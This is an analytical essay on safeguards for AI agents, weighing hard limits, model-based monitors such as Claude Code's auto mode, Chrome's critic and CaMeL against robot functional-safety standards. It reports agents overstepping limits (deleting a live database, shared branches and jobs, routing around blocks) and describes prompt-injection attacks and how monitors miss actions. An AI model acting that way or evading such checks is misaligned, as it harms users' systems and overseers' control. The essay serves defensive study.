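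The best remedy for PocketOS was probably to keep the credential out of the agent's hands. In this setup, a separate program holds the token, accepts only a few kinds of request from the agent, and adds the token to those. If deleting a volume isn't one of them, a request to delete one fails, whatever the agent's reason. If an agent has to hold a token, the token's owner can restrict it to staging. According to The Verge, PocketOS had not realised that its token gave this kind of access.

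A spending cap adds up what an agent has spent and blocks any purchase that would exceed a set total. Caps are useful against harm that builds up over many actions, such as renting more and more servers. A cap would not have prevented PocketOS from losing its database, because deleting a volume costs nothing and the loss took one call.

The software can also hold certain commands until a person approves them. Anyone at PocketOS who read that a command would delete the live volume would surely have refused it. Of the five limits, only this one needs somebody to pay attention every time.

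All five work without a trained model, but setting them up correctly takes effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

### People who approve everything

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

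Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

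The testers were not risking their own code, so 13.6 per cent probably understates how well people protect their own systems. The decline over the session, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, is stronger evidence because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Many users had switched off the approval step, so it could not catch anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without asking. They wanted to get on with the job, like factory workers who defeat a gate interlock by leaving a spare tongue in the switch.

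### Harm that depends on what the user meant

Fixed rules have another weakness that better discipline would not fix, which is that whether a command is correct can depend on what the user asked for. An Anthropic employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been correct if the user had asked the agent to delete the shared branches.

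A fixed rule can forbid all deletions on the server or allow them all, but it cannot account for what the user meant. Uploading code raises the same problem, because an upload is routine if the destination belongs to the team and a leak if it is public. A list of approved destinations handles most uploads, but it doesn't help when an agent told to "cancel my job" tries to cancel the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else.

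This is the best argument for model-based monitors. A trained model can, at least in principle, compare the command with the request, and it checks the thousandth command as thoroughly as the first.

### How Claude Code's monitor works

Anthropic's auto mode hands most approvals from the user to a monitor. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through without the monitor, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder.
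2. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the monitor before they run. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.
3. The monitor first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
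4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is present, the program ends.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor because they could persuade it, for instance with a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. When the developers included explanations and file contents, the monitor did worse on real cases. Withholding file contents also protects the monitor from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A separate model scans incoming material for such instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

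In PocketOS's case, a monitor like this would not have checked the step where the agent opened the file containing the token, because reading files needs no approval. It would have checked the call to Railway, and its block rules cover both the use of credentials found by searching and irreversible destruction. It would probably have blocked the call, but that is less certain than the protection a staging-only token would have given.

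Other monitors read the record after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this "asynchronous monitoring" separately from sandboxes and from monitors that block. It can lead staff to withdraw an agent's access or repair the damage, but it comes too late if the agent has deleted something that has no backup. It also works only when it is switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary for security specialists, describes an incident in which sub-agents deleted many jobs while running unmonitored and with permission checks skipped. The problem came to light through the damage. Limiting each agent's credential to its own jobs would have prevented most of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, and is building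 controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published error rates for the monitor on three sets of actions. The first set measures false alarms and the other two measure misses.

| Test set | Number of actions | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
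| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second check cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. A robot engineer choosing between unnecessary stops and injuries would keep the quick check. Anthropic's choice makes sense for users who would otherwise turn off all checks, which is the group it says auto mode is meant for. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

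The 17 per cent is the most relevant figure and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which a monitor might well miss more often.

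The monitor did somewhat better in later tests. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the monitor. Across those attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

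Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without it. The test is more informative about the similar automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time without the reviewer and 5.83 per cent with it, so the reviewer missed nearly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may be different.

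Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the controlled study but is much weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing, and another model graded the harm.

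Under a "hard deny", a recent addition to auto mode, the monitor is meant to block certain actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. Despite its name, a hard deny is not a hard limit in the sense of an interlock, because a trained model still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule. If the model mistakes an upload of secrets for a routine one, the upload goes through.

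### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

A monitor adds little protection if it fails on the same actions as the agent. The risk is greatest when both come from one developer, as in the original auto mode, where a Claude model monitored a Claude agent. The problem is worse with two computers that run the same person detector, since the two Claude models at least had different tasks and saw different material.

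The misses that Anthropic examined suggest that the problem is real. In most of them, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change put in order, but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Agents overstep for much the same reason, taking a loose request as permission for whatever seems helpful. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

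The error rates also fit this explanation. The monitor missed 17 per cent of the actions that real agents had wrongly attempted, but only 5.7 per cent of the artificial leaks. In every real attempt the agent has already misjudged the action, so any errors that the two models share will be common in that set. However, the two sets also contain different kinds of action, which alone could account for the gap. Testing a second monitor from another developer on the same 52 cases would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's two accounts report no such test.

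Tired people are not an independent safeguard either. In the study with paid testers, the monitor missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. They caught about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the monitor blocked, so the commands that were hard for the monitor were apparently also harder for people. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0 per cent for the monitor alone.

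Anthropic does not treat the monitor as sufficient for the most serious cases and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice picks out the right cases, but the approval figures give little reason to expect someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands to read the next one carefully. An access token without delete permission blocks a deletion even if both the monitor and the user miss it.

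### Chrome's mixture of fixed rules and models

Google's Chrome browser combines hard limits with model-based monitors. An agent that shops or books travel has to read pages that anyone may have written, including customer reviews with hidden instructions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes several layers of safeguards meant to keep such pages from causing an unwanted payment.

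The planning model, which reads the pages, proposes an action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it. The critic receives only a description of the action, so instructions hidden in a page cannot reach it directly. If the critic keeps rejecting proposals, the planning model can hand the task back to the user.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. In the full design, the agent may read certain sites and may click and type on only some of those. The browser enforces this by withholding content from all other sites from the model. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type.

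Some checks need no model. When the model composes a web address, the agent can open it only if the address is already publicly known, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. The browser asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. The user must also approve each sign-in that uses a saved password, and the model never has direct access to the password.

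The browser strictly enforces a list of allowed websites, like the network list around a sandbox, but a trained model, a variant of the critic, adds sites to the list if it judges them relevant to the task. If a user asked the agent to tidy up a test database in a cloud provider's control panel, that site would be relevant and the agent could click there. Chrome is supposed to ask the user before consequential actions, but Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", and the critic might approve deleting the wrong database. Parker gives no error rate for the critic.

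### CaMeL and rules outside the model

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, relies less on judgment. It divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task. A reading model handles emails, files and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can refuse a step, such as emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

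Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to delete a database. The planning model never receives the page, and the reading model can't delete anything. The finished program contains no deletion step, so the database isn't deleted. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, just as a light curtain's protection doesn't depend on recognising a worker.

The design limits how outside material can affect the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is sound. If the planning model misreads the user's request and writes a deletion into the program, only a separate rule against deletions will stop it. PocketOS's agent was not under attack, but a plan fixed in advance might still have saved the database, because the mismatched credential would have produced an error instead of a new plan. This also suggests why the design completes fewer tasks, since much of programming is reading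 unexpected errors and changing the plan.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that fetched the data and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

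The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and outside data between agents in separate channels. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Putting CaMeL on each agent scored almost perfectly even though that design has a known hole. An analysis of how data moves between agents exposed the hole, and that method is closer to tracing the wires of an interlock than to measuring a miss rate.

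Agents protected by Multi-CaMeL complete fewer tasks than unprotected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest of the five models they tested and larger for weaker ones. If that trend continues, the main argument against enforcing rules outside the model will weaken as agents improve. The monitor's problem with vague consent may not shrink in the same way, because a more capable agent can do more with a vague request.

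### What outsiders could establish

Nearly all the published figures on Claude Code's monitor come from Anthropic or companies it hired. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

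Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained them. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

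The reviewers could therefore find weaknesses in the monitoring but could not measure its miss rate, because they had only a document and could not test the monitor itself. A reader of the public report would have had even less information, and would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

A developer can be unaware that its own monitor isn't working. Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A robot's safety relay, by contrast, would have blocked a restart the first time its two channels disagreed. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

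## Could a monitor of an AI agent pass the tests set for robots?

ISO 13849-1 covers the control systems of machines, so it does not require a Performance Level for a coding agent's monitor, but the questions behind the standard still apply. If a monitor is the last safeguard between an agent and a live database, its owner needs to know what it should catch, how often it misses, and what happens when it breaks or changes. Some researchers want to apply functional safety methods to AI agents, while others think this would measure the wrong thing.

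### Proposals and objections

The most literal proposal is *Functional-Safety Framing*, from ANNIE, a small project that builds software for running AI agents. *Functional-Safety Framing* matches the Categories of ISO 13849-1 to agent designs. A model that calls tools directly corresponds to Categories B and 1. A moderator that checks the output afterwards corresponds to Category 2, because harm can occur between checks. Category 3 corresponds to a design in which a fixed program must approve the model's proposed action before it is carried out. Category 4 adds a self-check that runs faster than any action can finish. The project acknowledges that ANNIE has no certificate and that it publishes no failure rates.

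The comparison with Category 3 overstates the protection in ANNIE's design. Either channel of a two-channel gate can stop the arm alone, but in ANNIE's design only the fixed program can stop anything. The model doesn't count as a second channel because, like the program that moves a robot arm, it is what the protection guards against. One error in the fixed program could remove that protection, so by the standard's logic the design has a single channel. It may still be a good design, since a fixed program is much easier to check than a model.

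In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks, with a service robot as their example. One layer compares the plan with the user's intent and the rules, another checks that the surroundings are within the operating domain, and the third keeps the movement within physical limits. The probability that each layer works would be measured. Because the layers check different things, none can make up for another. In the worst case their failure probabilities add up, so three layers that each work 99 per cent of the time are guaranteed to all work only 97 per cent of the time.

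*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) borrows strategies that don't require estimating probabilities, such as designs that fail safely, compartments that keep damage from spreading, and devices for quick shutdown.

Besides objecting to failure rates, Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its risks can't be evaluated without a stated operating domain. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

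Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Drawing on Leveson's work, the paper argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Weather models make mistakes, for instance, but aviation can tolerate them because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. The paper responds to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which says that safety engineering is relevant to general-purpose AI but that extending it needs more work.

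Dobbe's weather example is a good argument for giving an unreliable model a backup safeguard, but not against measuring a monitor that has no backup. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer because it concerns what would be measured.

### A stated function and a test object

A light curtain's required function is to switch off its outputs when an object of a certain size enters its field. "Block harmful actions" is not a function in this sense, because a tester could not decide which actions count as harmful.

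The range of possible actions makes this worse. Robot standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so an engineer can calculate the worst case. An agent with a command line can do anything its permissions allow, and nobody can list all of that in advance. Developers can narrow the range by giving the agent a fixed set of tools. AgentDojo, a common test of how agents cope with hidden instructions, has four sets of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports that each set offers the agent between 11 and 28 tools, few enough for someone to go through one by one.

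With so few tools, a written policy can state the function. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into draft rules. A program that used no model then checked the drafts, and a fixed gate applied the rules that passed to every action. Huang and colleagues divided the work the same way for their robot cell, using a language model only during design.

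The check repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the airline drafts. One draft required the agent to identify the customer before any action, including the look-ups that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. With the gate, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and in the shop it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent.

The light curtain's test rod has a counterpart for some dangers, although Yu and colleagues don't make the comparison. AgentDojo's attackers pursue nine goals in the banking tasks. Seven of these goals depend only on whether the user named the target of the change, such as the account that receives a payment. An attacker can word the hidden instruction in endless ways, but the money still has to go to an account the user never named. A tester can therefore try such an account with every payment tool, much as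 a tester holds the rod in every part of the light curtain's field.

In 288 tests, the gate refused every call directed to the attacker's account. In 8 of them, the attack still diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, because the policy allows payments to previous recipients. Similarly, a light curtain designed to detect a 30 mm rod may miss something thinner, such as a finger.

No such test object exists when the danger depends on what the user meant, as with the agent told to "clean up old branches". A tester can only collect examples and ask people to label them, so the first two demands remain unmet for general monitors of coding agents.

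### One hundred actions an hour

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. These are assumed numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic. The rate of dangerous failures is

100 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.001 per hour

or one every six weeks of continuous work. That is a thousand times the upper limit of PL d. To get down to the limit, the monitor may miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 representative dangerous cases without a single miss. Anthropic's published set of real cases had 52.

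The agent in the example attempts something dangerous once every 100 hours, so collecting 30,000 natural cases would take three million hours, the same time as testing a robot cell for PL d. Someone would also have to recognise every case, including those the monitor missed. Writing artificial cases is quicker, but they may not resemble what agents really attempt.

The cases also have to be independent. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step an agent takes depends on its earlier steps, so the usual statistical bounds do not apply directly. If the 30,000 cases came from 300 long sessions, they could provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases.

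A hard limit, such as an access token without delete permission, greatly relaxes the requirement. The table shows how the test shrinks as hard limits block more of the dangerous actions.

| Dangerous actions that hard limits remove | Dangerous actions left, per hour | Permitted miss rate | Test cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
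| 99% | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 30 |

In the last row, the original monitor's 10 per cent miss rate is just low enough. Any developer could run a test with 30 cases.

Hard limits remove the dangers that are easy to define. The remaining cases mostly depend on what the user meant, and monitors are probably worse at those, so the 30 or 300 test cases have to come from what remains. At the 17 per cent miss rate that Anthropic reported for real overreach, hard limits would have to remove 99.94 per cent of the dangerous actions. Someone also has to verify that the limits do this, which PocketOS had not done with its token.

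PL d may be the wrong target. It describes one safety function on one machine, which can injure only the few people near it. A company can run 10,000 copies of an agent, and at the PL d limit they would produce about 88 dangerous failures a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage each failure can do, and no robot standard provides a scale for that damage.

### Two models that miss the same case

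Evidence on language models suggests that combining monitors won't meet the requirement, although it would be an easy way to do so if their misses were independent. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions would then both miss only 1 per cent, and four would all miss only one in 10,000.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on about a third of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

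n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2.

The same correlation would remove much of the benefit of a second monitor. If two monitors each missed 10 per cent of cases and their misses had a correlation of 0.391, both would miss about 4.5 per cent of cases, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent. This is only an illustration, because judging sentences is a different task from judging an agent's commands, and the correlation is not a measured value for the second.

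A monitor from another developer would probably help on average, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. But it also reports more overlap between accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point did little to reduce the overlap in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Using a different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested one as a judge, and it tended to fail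 in the same places as the language models.

A designer who wants to claim two channels therefore has to measure how often both miss the same dangerous action. Different brand names are poor evidence that two models fail independently. A fixed rule is a more promising second channel. It can be wrong too, but it won't misread a vague request the way a language model does.

### A safe state and a reaction time

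For an agent, the simplest safe state is doing nothing. Egawa and Mariani include a "fail-safe null action" among the possible back-ups for a learned component. If a monitor blocks a deletion, the database stays as it was. This makes an agent easier to stop safely than a humanoid robot, which has to keep its balance after a stop.

Stopping in the middle of a job is more dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If the monitor halts it halfway, neither database is complete, and the shop that relies on them may stop working. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a robot partway through a physical action can also create new risks, and proposes defining approved ways out of each action and testing them by withdrawing the robot's authorization at random moments.

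That test would transfer well to agents, because a developer can interrupt a simulated job thousands of times at no risk. Software also offers remedies that a robot lacks. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists dry runs, execution in stages and actions that compensate for earlier ones. Another survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), proposes forbidding irreversible actions unless a person has approved them or there is a verified way to undo them.

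Blocking one of an agent's actions doesn't have to end its task. In one set of tests in *APEX* (2026), the defence blocked an attacker's action in all 2,040 cases, and in all but 11 the agent returned to the user's task after making one new plan. But the tasks didn't need the blocked actions, and an agent that loses a step it does need can't recover as easily.

Reaction time is the easiest requirement for a monitor to meet. A worker keeps walking while a camera system processes the image, but a command can wait until the monitor has decided. A slow monitor therefore delays the agent without reducing safety, provided that the command stays blocked if the monitor crashes or fails to answer. In Shavit's system, for example, if the model that reviews suspicious calls hits an error, the call stays flagged. That model takes about 3.6 seconds per call, so reviewing all 100 actions in the example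 would add only six minutes to the hour. Yu and colleagues measured a larger delay. Their simulations took 74 per cent longer with a model that reads the whole conversation before each change. Waiting doesn't help when the monitor reads the record only after the agent has acted.

### Bypassing and changes

People who attack AI agents disguise instructions as customer reviews or invoices, whereas factory workers bypass gates but don't disguise themselves to fool a camera. In Pai's formula, the failure rate depends on how often each input occurs. For a robot, that depends on the factory, but an attacker can search for one input that the monitor gets wrong and send it every time. A monitor that misses one case in 10,000 in testing could therefore miss every case in an attack.

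The calculation with 100 actions an hour therefore holds only for the agent's own mistakes. Against attackers, an argument about structure is more useful than a miss rate. For example, Yu and colleagues observe that the money has to reach an unnamed account no matter how the attacker words the instruction.

An agent may also get round a block without any attacker, by trying another route to its goal. Shavit's figures are based on the assumption that it doesn't. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested attempts to bypass controls on agents with far-reaching permissions. A combination of fixed rules and a sandbox let through 9 of 117 attempts. Claude Opus 5, used for comparison without these controls, permitted 53 of 59. The two sets of attempts differed, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is very large. Even the lower rate, nearly 8 per cent, would be poor for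 an interlock.

A monitor needs new approval more often than a robot's safety system does, because a change to the agent or its tools matters as much as a change to the monitor. Test cases from before a model update show how the old agent tended to behave. Bensalem and colleagues note that after an update, the probabilities in their scheme have to come from new records of the agent at work.

The monitor's test is at least quick to repeat. At 3.6 seconds per case, a monitor could work through 30,000 recorded cases in 30 hours on one machine, whereas a robot detector would have to run for the full test hours again. But the developer must not have tuned the monitor on the same cases, and collecting new ones takes work.

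Approvals of single actions can go out of date too. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how an amount, a recipient or the state of the system may change between approval and execution, so that the approval no longer covers what the agent does. It seems straightforward to fix this by having the software tie each approval to the exact command and cancel the approval if anything changes.

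### Blocking whatever is not known to be safe

FreeMove avoided having to recognise people by treating every unexplained object as a person. The equivalent for an AI agent is to block every action not known to be safe. The safeguard then has to recognise only the actions the task requires, and it also stops dangerous actions that nobody anticipated.

In Shavit's system, a language model turns the user's request into a plan before the agent reads anything from outside. The plan lists the permitted tools, some of the permitted values and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact look-ups, so the code blocks the email however persuasive the instruction is.

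Shavit replayed recorded runs of an older agent. The strictest version cut successful attacks from 45.7 to 3.3 per cent, but it also flagged at least one call in 40 per cent of harmless tasks. Many of those calls only looked something up. Shavit therefore exempted 44 of the 69 tools, which only read the user's own data, and dropped the rules about order. Fetching a web page remained subject to control because the address can be used to send data out.

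According to the paper's summary, this milder version blocks 8.8 per cent of harmless tasks, and 4.3 per cent of attacks succeed. But the first figure counts only outright blocks, while the second assumes that the system also holds back calls it merely flags. If it does, it interrupts 27.6 per cent of harmless tasks, or 21.1 per cent when a reasoning model reviews the flagged calls. The reasoning model released none of the more than 220 harmful calls it reviewed, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a release rate of just over 1 per cent.

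| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Cost in legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for each request, all calls checked | 3.3%, down from 45.7% | 40% of tasks interrupted |
| Plan for each request, look-ups exempt, no rules about order | 4.3%, down from 45.7% | 27.6% of tasks interrupted |
| Fixed rules from a bank's policy | 0%, down from 46.5% | 70.8% of tasks completed, down from 79.2% |

The last row comes from Yu and colleagues, who used a different agent. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Only the file contains the account number, so the gate blocks the payment, just as FreeMove would have stopped for an unfamiliar casting.

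A robot that stops for a cart loses a few seconds, but an agent that stops usually needs a person to respond. If a rule blocks too much, that person can get tired and start waiving it. AgentDojo tasks take three to five calls each, so 100 actions an hour would be 20 to 33 tasks, and the milder version of Shavit's system would interrupt between five and nine of them. At that rate, one person would answer 50 requests in about a working day. By their 50th request, Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands.

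Blocking some actions can help an agent complete more tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed gates raised the success rate of an airline agent running GPT-5.2 from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent by stopping it from making changes that the policy forbids. The experiment was small and has not been replicated, but Yu and colleagues also found that their airline agent succeeded more often with the gate.

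The results suggest that blocking by default suits agents with few tools and a written policy much better than it suits coding agents. *Sapien* (2026) found that rules often prevent an agent from finishing its task because the model that writes them cannot see the environment the agent will work in and makes wrong assumptions about it. Factory engineers know the shape of the castings before the robot starts, whereas a programmer often learns which commands a repair needs only after the first few have failed.

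The plan in Shavit's system is also only partly a hard limit, because a trained model determines what counts as known to be safe. An attacker cannot influence that decision, since the model receives only the request and the list of tools. But if the model treats "clean up old branches" as permission to delete shared branches, the plan will include the deletion and the code will allow it.
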